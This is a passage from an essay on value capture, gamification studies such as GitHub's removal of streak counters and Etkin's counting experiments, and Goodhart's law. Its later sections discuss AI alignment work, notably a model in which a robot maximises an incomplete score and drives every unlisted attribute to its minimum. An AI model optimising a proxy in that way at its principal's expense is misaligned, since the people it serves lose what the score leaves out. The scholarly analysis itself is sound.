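*The Value of Value Capture* (Ridge, 2021), a reply to Nguyen's earlier book *Games*, argues that some people may be better off with a value that is too simple. Ridge agrees that someone who gives up the gym and yoga to get her ten thousand steps has gained nothing. He also notes that Nguyen allows gamification where the goal was simple to begin with, as in learning a language with the app Duolingo. Even there, Clare (2026), in *The Score by C Thi Nguyen review*, describes becoming so obsessed with points that his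 place on the leaderboard mattered more than meaningful learning. Ridge's own exception is for cases where the simple value helps because it is inaccurate.

His example is someone who enjoys wine with dinner and with friends. Ideally she would drink in moderation. But her genes put her at unusual risk of alcoholism, she has been through periods of binge drinking, and she would lose her career, family and reputation if she became an alcoholic. The risk from any one drink is tiny, so she decides each time that the drink is worth it, but over enough drinks the total risk becomes unacceptable.

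Ridge doesn't put figures on the risk, but suppose each drink carries a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of making her an alcoholic. If she has three drinks a week for about twenty years, or about 3,000 in all, her chance of avoiding alcoholism is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, which is about 74 percent. Her risk of alcoholism has grown from 0.01 percent for one drink to about 26 percent for all of them.

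This growth isn't enough to produce Ridge's problem, because if each risk of this kind is worth taking, all of them are worth taking together. Suppose an ordinary drink gives her 1 unit of pleasure and alcoholism would do her 8,000 units of harm. The expected harm of a drink, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is then 0.8 units, so the drink is worth having. All 3,000 drinks together are also worth having, since their expected harm is about 2,100 units and their expected pleasure about 2,600, even if the pleasure stops once alcoholism begins. If alcoholism would instead do 20,000 units of harm, each drink has an expected harm of 2 units, and she should refuse the first one.

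The problem arises when she gives less weight to a distant harm than to tonight's pleasure. If she counts the 20,000 units at a quarter of their value, the expected harm from a drink seems to be only half a unit. She accepts every time, and over the twenty years she can expect about 5,200 units of harm in return for at most 3,000 of pleasure. Ridge's description seems to assume a similar discounting. He treats the woman on each occasion as a separate player in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by drinking, whatever the others do, but all do worse if they all drink than if none do. That makes sense only if each player cares more about her own evening than about the rest of the woman's life. Smoking would pose the same problem even if it weren't addictive. Ridge quotes the philosopher Richard Holton's smoker, who reasons that one more cigarette hardly matters and that cancer is "all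 in the future".

A rule never to drink would protect her. On these figures, the rule is right about ordinary evenings, when the wine isn't worth the risk, but wrong about rare occasions such as champagne at her daughter's wedding, which might be worth 5 units to her. She may still do better to follow it without exception, because if she lets herself judge which evenings are special, she is likely to find many of them. More drastic falsehoods might protect her further. Ridge takes up the philosopher Richard Joyce's suggestion that a drunkard whose friend has died of drink should tell himself that the same will happen to him if he drinks, even if the real chance is, say, 10 percent.

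Ridge concludes that "wrong values" can mean either inaccurate values, as when someone thinks a thing worse than it is, or values that make their holder's life go worse. The two usually go together, but not in the drinker's case, and Ridge thinks Nguyen moves from one meaning to the other without noticing. This charge has less force against the 2024 paper, since the tailoring argument was always about how well people's aims serve their lives.

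The example still counts against Nguyen. The drinker gets into trouble by learning from experience, because nearly every glass of wine goes well and the harm comes late or never. Millgram's method works badly when good experiences are misleading evidence. This limits the tailoring argument in the cases of drinking, smoking and gambling, but hardly affects it for John and Shelley, who could have found out in one evening whether they liked opera.

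Ridge thinks apps can help people hold on to the simple rule. Nomo, for example, counts the time since a user's last drink to the minute and issues a chip at each milestone. Whether this is value capture depends on how she uses it. Suppose she decides in a calm moment, perhaps with a doctor, that she shouldn't drink, and reviews the decision once a year. The counter is then a controlled proxy, even though she refuses to reconsider on any particular evening. Holton and the philosopher Michael Bratman would say she has adopted a policy, and she doesn't have to believe anything false to keep it. It is closer to capture if she can keep from drinking only by never examining the belief behind the rule, or if the count has become what she cares about.

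A lapse would probably show whether a drinker cared about her original reasons for stopping or about the day count. If she stopped for her health and her family, she has nearly as much reason to stop again the next morning, but if she cared about reaching 400 days, she has lost all of them and may see no point in stopping at one glass. Ridge acknowledges evidence that strict rules can backfire in this way. Alcoholics Anonymous teaches its members that they are one drink away from being drunks, and some who slip decide all is lost and binge. Ridge suggests that a milder belief, that the risk of a drink is never worth it, might work better. For someone like his drinker, that belief is very nearly true, so she may need little or no false belief to stay sober. The case for value capture proper is strongest for people who can't keep to a policy without a false belief, and how many such people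 there are is an empirical question.

### Targets that people have to share

Nguyen makes his strongest concession about large collective projects, where he thinks the benefits of a standard value can outweigh its poor fit. Cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates both need many people to work towards one precise target. A health service couldn't tell how well it was doing if every town defined "vaccinated" differently.

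Nguyen uses value swamping to explain why the harm remains when people set the targets themselves. The humanities departments at his university could fit their demands to their own situation more than a law school can shape its ranking, but the demands still left out creative work. Value capture by an institution is therefore a problem both because the values come from outside and because they have to work at a large scale. Participation solves only the first problem, and he doesn't think better procedures would solve the second.

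Nguyen proposes value federalism, in which people pursue some values at the largest scale, some in small communities and some alone. A federal country similarly sets some laws nationally and leaves others to states or cities, depending on whether uniformity or local fit matters more. He sees the point of a shared target for emissions, but finds it much harder to see what anyone gains when everybody has the same idea of fitness, good music or family life. His proposal also confines large-scale targets to the projects that need them. For example, an official could try to raise the vaccination rate at work without scoring her friendships at home.

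This is sensible, but it leaves out two things that real federations have or need. A federal country usually has a constitution and courts to settle which level decides, whereas Nguyen's examples are mostly ones where the answer is easy. Schooling is harder, because standard grades make it easy for students to move between schools, even if a teacher's comments would help them more. Value federalism also requires people to keep a work target out of the rest of their lives, which captured people have stopped doing. Nguyen seems to know this. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that near the end of *The Score* Nguyen asks how to stop playing somebody else's game and answers, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

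### Gamified work and who answers for it

So far, the people being scored have mostly chosen the score themselves, but at work the employer usually chooses it, and the most common complaint is exploitation. Ridge, who is hopeful about gamification elsewhere, shares some of this concern, and cites the game designer Ian Bogost among critics who say that gamification can exploit workers and that greed drives it. In a 2018 article, the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim argued that most gamified work isn't wrongfully exploitative. Kim and Werbach's framework in *More than Just a Game* (2016) covers exploitation, manipulation, other harms and effects on character.

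Exploitation and value capture can occur separately. Disney's hospitality workers hated the leaderboard that pushed them to work harder, so it hadn't captured their values, but Disney may well have exploited them. A charity volunteer who comes to care only about her logged hours has had her values captured, even if nobody is taking advantage of her. Whether an employer treats workers unfairly depends on factors outside the tailoring argument, such as who benefits from the extra effort and whether anyone could refuse.

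*Redemption Through Play?* examines one proposed remedy. It attributes to critics of current practice the view that gamification at work is ethical when it lets people reach authentic happiness. An employer who tried this would have to design for a standard idea of happiness across the whole workforce, and Nguyen expects that kind of value to fit people badly.

Gamification also complicates praise and blame. Nyholm (2024), in *Gamification, Side Effects, and Praise and Blame for Outcomes*, discusses the ice bucket challenge of the 2010s, in which people filmed themselves pouring iced water over their heads to draw attention to the disease ALS. Kim imagined two friends, Kent and Taylor, who take part only for the likes. More people hear about ALS as a result, but Kim thinks their act loses much of its moral worth, and that the friend who drew them in is manipulative in one respect. Nyholm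 agrees that Kent and Taylor deserve little praise, though he would give them more if they cared somewhat about ALS and needed the likes as a push. He adds that when the stakes are very high, as in preventing devastating climate change, it may not matter much why people act.

Companies are a harder case, because their users do most of the acting. Nyholm's running app ranks him against his wife and father-in-law. All three run more and get healthier, and when they need new gear they think first of the shoe brand behind the app, though none of them runs to help the brand. Nyholm holds a company fully responsible for directly aiming to get people to behave in ways that have bad side effects, even though people are mainly responsible for their own actions and the company might blame its users for any bad results. He accepts that users bear some blame for bad side effects they foresee, but less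 than if they had aimed at them.

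## What happens when points, streaks and leaderboards are added or removed

In Nyholm's example, three members of a family run more because an app ranks them against each other. We can't tell from their mileage alone whether they still enjoy running, or whether they now care more about the ranking than about their health. Research on points, streaks and leaderboards has the same problem. Researchers usually measure what people do, and sometimes also ask how much they enjoy it. But value capture concerns what people care about and how they reason, which researchers have rarely measured.

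### GitHub removes its streak counters

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Every profile used to have a calendar of the programmer's activity, with two counters below it showing her current and longest streaks of consecutive days with a contribution. On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed both counters without warning but kept the calendar. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, treated the removal as a natural experiment. Because developers hadn't expected the change, if their habits shifted abruptly that week, the missing counters are the likely reason.

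The researchers selected 433,138 developers from records of 32.5 million accounts, keeping those who had saved at least 100 changes to code and whose location they could infer. They needed the location because GitHub stores all times in one time zone, so work done on a Monday evening in San Francisco is recorded as Tuesday's. They then rebuilt the counter each developer would have seen each day.

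The share of developers on a streak of at least 20 days fell right after the change, in one of the largest drops in three years. After a holiday or a server failure, the share usually recovered about 20 days later, as people built new streaks, but this time the decline lasted. The table's first two rows compare streaks that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 with those from the same weeks of 2017. The other rows compare the year before the change with the year after.

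| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of streaks longer than 14 days | almost 26 days | 22 days |
| Streaks of at least 14 days that went on past 100 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Weekend share of contributions, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Weekend share, developers with a streak of 20 days or more | 24.33% | 23.99% |
| Days with only one contribution, within streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |

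After the counters were removed, a streak that had reached two weeks was less than half as likely to pass 100 days. But of the streaks that began on the five Mondays before the removal, only about half a percent lasted more than a week, and the average streak lasted a little over two days both before and after. The counters seem to have had a strong effect on a small group and very little on everyone else.

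The change in weekend work was tiny over the full year, even among developers with long streaks. Moldon and colleagues found a larger drop when they estimated the sudden change around the date itself. The weekend share fell by 9.9 percentage points when they compared one week on either side, by 3.7 points with two weeks and by 2.4 with three. An estimate that shrinks this quickly suggests a brief disturbance more than a lasting change of habit. When they repeated the test with false dates, no earlier date in 2016 produced as large a drop as the real one, although some dates in September and October came close. However, the American Memorial Day holiday fell on 30 May that year, so even the narrowest comparison includes its long weekend, and some of the drop may be due to people going away.

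Days with a single contribution are better evidence that people were working for the counter. A developer who makes only one contribution on a day in the middle of a long streak may well have logged in to save the streak. Such days were most common near the end of long streaks. Before the change, they made up over 40 percent of the days there, and afterward about 36 percent. Moldon and colleagues suspect that these contributions weren't worth much, but they didn't assess the code.

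They also looked for signs that developers imitated their contacts. Among developers who followed each other, they measured how strongly those with long streaks tended to be connected to one another, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means that developers with and without long streaks don't mix at all. In the year after the change, the figure fell from 0.045 to 0.021 for streaks of 32 days or more and from 0.079 to 0.055 for 15 days, but barely changed for 8 days, going from 0.089 to 0.091. The researchers conclude that the counters had spurred people to keep up with their contacts' streaks.

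This is the weakest of the main findings. The earlier figure seems to be based on each developer's longest streak to date, but the later one on only the following twelve months, which could produce some of the fall. Long streaks had also become rarer everywhere. Before the change, a developer with a 32-day streak was about nine times as likely to have a contact with one as she would have been if streaks were distributed at random. A year later she was about ten times as likely, so by that comparison imitation didn't decline.

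Developers on streaks of more than 200 days at first carried on as before. In China, streaks of 20 days stayed about as common as they had been, which the researchers tentatively attribute to longer working hours. But they also write that the decline at the time of the change was similar in all four countries they compared, which is hard to reconcile with the finding for China.

Another group of more than 1,600 developers had copied a template for a challenge to write code on 100 days in a row. Many of them gave up as soon as the counters disappeared. Others kept going, perhaps because the template included a journal for keeping count. Many of those who reached 100 days stopped before they got to 105, as people usually do once they reach the goal of a game.

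The study has no comparison group of developers who kept their counters. GitHub's blog post from the same day is titled "More contributions on your profile", so the counters may not have been the only thing that changed. But the fall in long streaks was so large and lasting that removing the counters very probably caused much of it.

It is less clear what this shows about the developers' values. A developer who stops when her counter disappears was motivated at least partly by the counter. But the counters were public, and employers look at GitHub profiles. Someone who kept up a streak to impress employers would have stopped once they could no longer see it, even if she never valued the streak herself. She would be like the law schools that pursued a rank they despised.

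A sudden stop fits some forms of value capture better than others. It fits a person who relied on the display to judge whether she was a serious programmer, as Nguyen's Twitter user relies on likes to judge whether a joke was funny. Without the display, she has nothing to judge by. It fits less well with a person who has made daily coding her own aim, since she can count the days herself. The developers with more than 200 days may have been like her, or they may have had a habit that no longer needed a motive. So we can't be sure whether a counter had captured someone's values just from whether they stopped.

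### Counting without a goal

In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) added counters to activities and asked people how much they enjoyed themselves. In each of six experiments, some participants could see how much they had done. They had no target and earned nothing extra for doing more.

In the first experiment, 105 students spent ten minutes colouring in simple shapes. Those who saw a running count finished 8.7 shapes on average, compared with 6.9 for the others. They enjoyed it less (4.6 versus 5.1 on a seven-point scale), and independent judges rated their drawings as less creative. The counter might have reduced enjoyment just by interrupting the colouring, so in a follow-up with 160 people, Etkin had the control group click after every shape too, and showed them a random letter. Those who saw the count still coloured more and enjoyed it less.

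Two experiments used pedometers. In the first, Etkin offered one group of students a pedometer for the day, and all but four accepted. A control group wore pedometers with the lid taped shut, supposedly to test their comfort. The students who could see their steps rated their enjoyment of walking at 4.8, against 5.3 in the control group. They also walked more, but the difference is suspiciously large. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, it is about 2.6 times as many steps, and the typical total for the taped group was only about 1,100 between morning and early evening. Some of the taped devices may not have recorded properly. In the second experiment, with 100 students, people who could see their steps also reported feeling less happy and satisfied at the end of the day. This was true even of a group who were free to ignore the number, though most of them looked.

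Etkin's explanation is that a count draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work. If so, counting should do less harm to activities people already regard as work. In the fourth experiment, 310 students read a book excerpt for eight minutes, with or without a page count. Among students told nothing in particular about reading, the count lowered enjoyment from 6.0 to 5.2. Among those first told that reading is useful and educational, enjoyment was 5.2 without the count and 5.6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In a further test with 300 readers, the count seemed to raise enjoyment slightly for those given the goal of reading as many pages as possible, though this result was also uncertain.

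This helps to explain why a score can be enjoyable in a board game but make a walk dull. Players already want the tokens, so counting them helps with what they are trying to do, whereas someone out for a walk wasn't trying to produce steps.

The last two experiments took the counter away. In one, 236 people recruited online read for eight minutes, some with a page count, and then for two more minutes without one. Those who had seen the count read less in the final two minutes, 3.75 pages against 4.20 for the rest. In the other, 66 students could choose whether to keep reading. Of those who had seen a count, 9 (27 percent) did so, compared with 16 (48 percent) of the rest. Etkin reports this difference as statistically significant, but a standard chi-squared test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

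Several of the effects on enjoyment are also borderline, but they all point the same way. So it is reasonable to believe that counting can make an enjoyable activity a little less enjoyable, at least briefly and when people have no goal.

Reduced enjoyment is different from value capture, and the two can have opposite effects on whether someone continues an activity. The readers who had seen a page count found the reading less fun, and fewer of them went on with it, so they were still acting on how the activity felt. A captured person might have kept reading anyway, as Nguyen went on chasing climbing grades. Etkin's experiments may show how a count starts to spoil an activity, but they were far too short to show anyone coming to value the count instead.

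Etkin asked 104 people whether they would like a count of their steps, and 88 percent said yes. Participants also predicted that the count would make walking more enjoyable. If people generally expect this and are wrong, their willingness to buy a tracker is weaker evidence that the tracker is good for them than it first appears.

### Rewards and interest

Etkin extended older psychological research on whether paying people for something they like makes them like it less. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation* describes the classic design. In one early experiment, researchers chose the nursery school children who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity and rewarded some of them for drawing. After the rewards stopped, the rewarded children drew less than the others.

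Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies of rewards in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Rewards for taking part in an activity reduced how much people freely chose to do it later by 0.40 standard deviations. Rewards for finishing reduced it by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. These effects are small to moderate by the usual conventions. Self-reported interest fell less, by 0.15 with rewards for taking part and 0.17 with rewards for finishing. Positive feedback raised motivation.

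When critics pooled the evidence again, they reached a milder conclusion. They found that rewards increased people's motivation to do dull tasks, and that on interesting tasks rewards did harm mainly when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. The evidence is also limited because nearly all the studies used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation*, and many of the participants were young children.

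Neither side's results settle what effect a streak counter will have. It resembles the most harmful rewards in that people know about it in advance and get full credit for turning up, however little they do. But people can't spend a streak, and it works as praise for persistence. The effect may depend on whether a person sees the number as a reward for taking part or as encouragement, and that view could change when the streak is at risk of ending.

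### When the streak becomes the goal

UDaily's *How streaks motivate us* describes how the marketing researcher Jackie Silverman noticed the power of streaks on a trip to a brewery. Her husband had been regularly logging craft beers on an app called Untappd, but he didn't bother that day. He explained that it no longer seemed important because he had forgotten to log the week before.

Silverman and Barasch (2022) ran seven studies on streaks, reported in *On or Off Track*. They found that people were more likely to repeat a behaviour when a log showed their streak as intact rather than broken, regardless of what they had actually done. In one experiment, some participants could keep a streak going with either of two games, while others had to stick to one. UDaily reports that among people who had played identically, those with an intact streak were much more motivated. A broken streak had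 a larger effect when people blamed themselves for the break, and a smaller one when they could "repair" the streak afterwards.

This is stronger evidence about goals than the GitHub study offers, because the experimenters changed only the log. Silverman and Barasch conclude that people treat keeping a streak as a meaningful goal in itself. But they compared intact streaks with broken ones, so their results don't show whether people with an intact streak did more than they would have done without any log. Having a streak as one goal is also not the same as value capture, since a person can want both to learn Italian and to reach day 200, and most of the time one lesson serves both.

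Scientific American reports that Silverman and Barasch documented 101 instances of apps that use streaks, including Snapchat, Wordle and Duolingo. Barasch told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that she sees streaks as a "win-win", because people who log an activity are usually pushing themselves to accomplish something, and their return visits make money for the company. That seems right as long as people who keep up the streak are also accomplishing what they set out to do.

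Streaks can also get people to work for less. Six preregistered studies in the management journal OBHDP (2025) tested pay that rises as a worker completes several tasks in a row. People did more work for this pay than for a larger, steady rate. The researchers think that streaks strengthen people's commitment to earning as much as possible. If so, the workers' aim was money all along, and the streak changed how hard they pursued it but not what they valued, which an employer could still find very useful.

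The most detailed study of how people reason about a streak is *The dark side of streaking* (Ingalls, Larade and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 17 recreational runners whose streaks had ended. Each had run at least a mile every day for 100 days or more, in several cases for years. Many had run while injured. Some described "streak savers", slow runs of exactly one mile done only to keep the streak going. One man ran in severe pain for a month or two, and took a lot of ibuprofen to sleep, before seeing a doctor. A woman who was due for surgery stayed up until midnight to fit in one last day.

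These runners weren't responding to a boss or a pay scheme, and many presumably took up running for reasons that a painful mile doesn't serve. The most attached runners based decisions on the streak that they should have based on their health. That looks like value capture, at least for a while. Another runner in the same study stayed in control. He noticed that he was doing the minimum to keep his number going, decided that this "defeated the purpose of trying to be fitter", and stopped. He had expected to regret it and didn't. The three runners who ended their streaks by choice, without an injury, described no grief, whereas several of the others did.

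After their streaks ended, everyone who was physically able to run went back to it regularly, although one woman hardly ran for over a year. Seven decided against another streak, some because they liked having days off. Nobody regretted streaking, and all 17 thought it had been good for them overall. So streaking hadn't destroyed their love of running, even when they had put the streak ahead of their own judgement about an injury. But Ingalls and colleagues recruited through a Facebook group for streak runners, which people who gave up running altogether when their streak broke are unlikely to have been reading. Interviews with 17 volunteers also can't show how common any of this is.

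### Where scores help

Many studies find that gamification does what its designers hope. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* pooled 31 experimental studies of schoolchildren and found an average gain in motivation of 0.65 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.87), which is sizeable for a classroom technique. Other recent meta-analyses of gamified learning also find average benefits but disagree about their size.

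The analysts estimated that about 89 percent of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so a teacher who adds points to her lessons can't assume that her class will gain the average 0.65. "Gamification" covers both a story about explorers and a public ranking of eleven-year-olds, and there is no reason to expect them to work equally well. A gain while the points are in place also doesn't show what happens after they are removed, which is when most of the harm in the reward experiments appeared.

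But these findings count against the idea that scores always destroy interest. Schoolwork is often closer to Etkin's reading-as-work than to a walk taken for pleasure, so a pupil who finds fractions dull has little enjoyment to lose and may even come to like them.

The evidence from workplaces is also mixed. *Achievement Unlocked* (Ayoup, Costa and Shihab, 2022) studied a multinational company that began awarding badges in January 2019 to get its programmers to adopt practices such as automated testing. Across 333 software projects, adoption of some practices sped up by at least 60 percent, and by as much as six times. Of 45 developers who answered a survey, 73 percent found the badges helpful for learning about the practices and adopting them.

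Adopting these practices was meant to improve the software, but the evidence that it did was less clear. Teams that earned badges for testing made a larger share of bug-fixing changes but fewer changes overall. Teams with badges for code review and quality tools delivered faster. The badges were not assigned at random, and the company had published guidelines on the same practices six months earlier, so the badges may not explain all of these differences.

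The design left little room for value capture. The badges were voluntary and belonged to teams, and the company avoided ranking teams or singling out individuals. Each badge came with an explanation of what the practice was for. Ayoup and colleagues found that developers cared mostly about practical benefits, such as reduced manual work, and less about achievement or competition. The scheme sounds like a controlled proxy on a large scale. One badge required comments from colleagues on only 10 percent of proposed changes, so a team that cared only about badges could have stopped there. The survey suggests that most developers had better reasons for following the practices, though people who had come to care about the badges might have given the same answers.

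### What a direct test would measure

A direct test of value capture would have to begin before people had a score. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who run for pleasure, ask each what she wants from running, and have her choose between routes that add more steps and routes with the hills or views she says she likes. They would then give half the runners a step counter they could read and the other half a sealed one, as Etkin did, but for a year instead of a day. The counts would stay private and earn nothing, so nobody would have an outside incentive to raise them.

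At the end, the runners would choose between routes again. If those with working counters had shifted towards the flat, high-step routes and the others hadn't, the counter would have changed what they chose. That wouldn't be enough to show value capture, because a runner might have tried the canal path for the steps and found that she loved it. To see how she responds to evidence against the metric, the researchers could have everyone keep a short diary after each run, then show her from her own entries that she had been happier on the hill. If the step count was a controlled proxy, she should go back to the hill at least some of the time. If she agrees that the hill was better but still takes the canal path for the steps, the count has probably captured her values.

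Testing runners who still say they run for pleasure would require a further step. The researchers could ask each runner how the month had gone, either before or after she saw her total. Some runners, who had agreed in advance to occasional false feedback, would see a wrong total. A runner who rated a miserable month as good because the number was high would be showing application capture. Silverman and Barasch's experiments suggest that this is practical, since they also varied the log while behaviour stayed the same.

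Finally, the researchers would take the counters away and keep observing the runners. A runner who had only used the counter for motivation might run less but choose the hill when she did go out. One whose values had changed might look for another counter, or start counting in her head. The experiment would have to be long, because some Fitbit wearers told Nguyen they had forgotten why they started, and it had taken them years to notice.

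## How value capture differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which also describes how measures go wrong, is older and better known than value capture. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. Most people now know the law in a looser form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

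Value capture and Goodhart's law describe different failures, and Nguyen doesn't cite Goodhart in his 2024 paper. Goodhart's law is about the connection between a measure and a goal, while value capture is about what happens to the goal. The runner who circles her kitchen for her last four hundred steps looks like an example of Goodhart's law, because her step count used to reflect how much she had enjoyed being outdoors and now includes laps of her kitchen.

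### Four ways a step count can mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation breaks down the statistical relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". It distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can affect a step count.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error. Suppose a woman's true daily total varies around 8,000 steps with a standard deviation of 2,000, and her counter adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1,000, both normally distributed. Error then accounts for a fifth of the variance in her readings, so when the counter shows 12,000, which is 4,000 above her average, she should expect about 800 of those extra steps to be error. Every inexact measure has this fault. It does little harm here because the days with the highest readings are still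 her most active days on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this as the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' theorem can be used to correct for it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm depends on how often large errors occur. If the counter occasionally records a bumpy bus ride as 30,000 steps, most of the highest readings will come from bus rides, and picking out those days will tell the woman almost nothing about her exercise. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

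Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Someone who usually walks between 3,000 and 12,000 steps a day may find that she gets fitter whenever she walks more. At 40,000 steps her knees give out, which she could not have predicted from her earlier records.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. On evenings when the runner took the hill, the climb both raised her total and improved her mood. Pacing the kitchen raises her total without improving her mood. Similarly, a teacher who alters her pupils' test scores hasn't taught them anything.

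Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. An insurer offers a discount to customers who walk 10,000 steps a day, and one of them clips her step counter to her dog. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases like this cobra effects, after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes this classification, arguing that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional effects. The second objection seems fair, since the woman's reading of 12,000 would overstate her walking even if nobody had ever tried to raise it.

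### When nobody notices the error

In each of these cases, someone still wants what the measure was supposed to track. The insurer wants healthy customers and will object if it finds out about the dog. The walker with bad knees wants to be fit, so she has a reason to cut back. Under value capture, the person who would have objected no longer cares about the original goal, or can no longer judge it separately from the measure.

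Either problem can occur without the other. A dean who despises the law school rankings but manipulates them anyway is subject to Goodhart's law, though his values are intact. A walker may come to care only about her step count while the walking still keeps her as fit as she wanted to be. Her values have been captured, but the step count still works as a measure of her fitness. If it no longer worked, she would have no reason to stop pursuing it.

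Suppose a man has ten hours a week for exercise and divides them between walking and climbing. The true value of his week is 2√s + 2√c, where *s* is his hours of walking and *c* his hours of climbing, so each extra hour of an activity adds less than the one before. He then buys a device that counts only his walking.

| Hours walking (his score) | Hours climbing | True value of the week |
|---|---|---|
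| 2 | 8 | 8.49 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.94 |
| 8 | 2 | 8.49 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.32 |

The best split is five hours of walking and five of climbing, which gives his week a value of 8.94. If he maximises his score, he walks for all ten hours and the value is 6.32. His score doubles from 5 to 10, while the true value falls by 29 percent. Giving up the last hour of climbing lowers the value by 1.68, more than giving up the previous four hours combined.

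The score is sometimes a good guide. If he had started with two hours of walking, following it would have improved his weeks until he reached five hours. That is one reason people come to trust a measure that later misleads them.

If the man still has his old values, he can tell that his weeks have become worse, blame the device, and go back to the climbing wall. But if the score has captured his values, he judges each week by the hours he walked, so the week with no climbing seems to be the best he has ever had, and by his own standard he has made no mistake.

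This makes it harder to explain why he is worse off, since he is getting what he now wants. The illustration avoids the difficulty by stipulating that the formula describes how well his weeks go, whatever he thinks of them, but nobody has such a formula in real life. The tailoring argument is a partial substitute, because boredom or dread in the tenth hour of walking would be evidence that the new aim suits him badly. But if he spends a year absorbed in his walks and enjoys them as much as he ever enjoyed climbing, it is hard to say what he has lost, and he may simply have changed his mind about exercise.

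### Leaving things off the list

The man's device measures one of the two things that matter to him. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case, in which someone optimises an incomplete list of what matters.

Their model has a person and a robot. The world has several attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a score based on only some of the attributes, and the robot raises that score as far as it can.

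Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the list ends up at its minimum. Suppose the man has finished maximising his walking but still climbs for half an hour. He could raise his score by walking for ten of those minutes instead, so he can't have finished.

An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded). The second is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. The man can't climb for fewer than zero hours, so his loss stops at 6.32. If he were neglecting his savings or his marriage, the floor might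 be much lower.

The result describes where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there. The robot also never tires, whereas a man with a step counter has a job and gets sore feet, so he will usually stop well before the limit. The NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) include a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth connects this model to Nguyen's work and argues that compactness is the wrong condition. This condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although pursuing a proxy can clearly do harm even with such a limit. It also doesn't guarantee harm in the cases it covers, because a high floor can leave the person better off than at the start.

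Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which fully optimising the score is worse than doing nothing. It holds when the score omits some feature that starts above its floor, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting point. The man who began with five hours of each activity meets this condition, because no week without climbing is worth more than 6.32.

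A second man has the same values and the same ten free hours, but he walks for one hour, climbs for one and spends the other eight on the sofa, which he doesn't value. His week is worth 4. If he buys the device and maximises his walking, he gives up climbing but ends with a week worth 6.32, which is 2.62 less than the best possible week and 2.32 more than his old one. Neth measures these differences separately, as ideal and actual proxy loss. On this reasoning, a crude score could greatly help people who hardly exercise and still make things worse for people who already have a balanced week.

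Neth concludes that value capture is often bad because pursuing a proxy eventually lowers true utility. This explains well why a captured value can be harmful, but the proposed remedies show that it leaves out part of the problem.

One remedy Neth discusses is to pursue the proxy until life starts getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only some sense of whether things are improving, not a written formula. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the person keep revising the score to cover whatever currently matters most. When the man is walking for seven hours and climbing for three, a little more climbing is worth about 0.58 per hour and a little more walking about 0.38. He should therefore score his climbing instead until the two rates are equal, at five hours each.

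Both remedies depend on the man's own judgement. If he now judges his weeks by the hours he walked, he will think each increase up to ten is an improvement, and he will never see a reason to score his climbing. Value capture therefore prevents the usual remedy for Goodhart's law. A measure that has only drifted from its goal can do a lot of damage, but people who still hold the goal can correct it.

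### Is it only bad incentives?

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why employees with several tasks may neglect the ones nobody measures. Suppose a teacher divides her effort between preparing pupils for tests, which her school can measure, and making them curious, which it can't. A bonus for test scores makes test preparation pay better, so she spends more effort on it and less on making pupils curious. A larger bonus can therefore leave the school worse off. If the unmeasured work is important enough, and the teacher would put some effort into it without a bonus, the school may do best to pay her a flat salary.

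Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* applies related work on contracts to AI. Employers can't write contracts that cover everything they care about, and AI designers have a similar difficulty when they specify a system's objective.

A sceptic could say that value capture is just this problem under a new name. Law schools pursued their rank because applicants and donations depended on it, and academics count citations because promotion committees do. Even John and Shelley may have enjoyed the admiration of other Fitbit wearers. The sceptic is hard to refute by observing behaviour, since a man whose insurer pays him to walk for ten hours acts just like one whose values have been captured.

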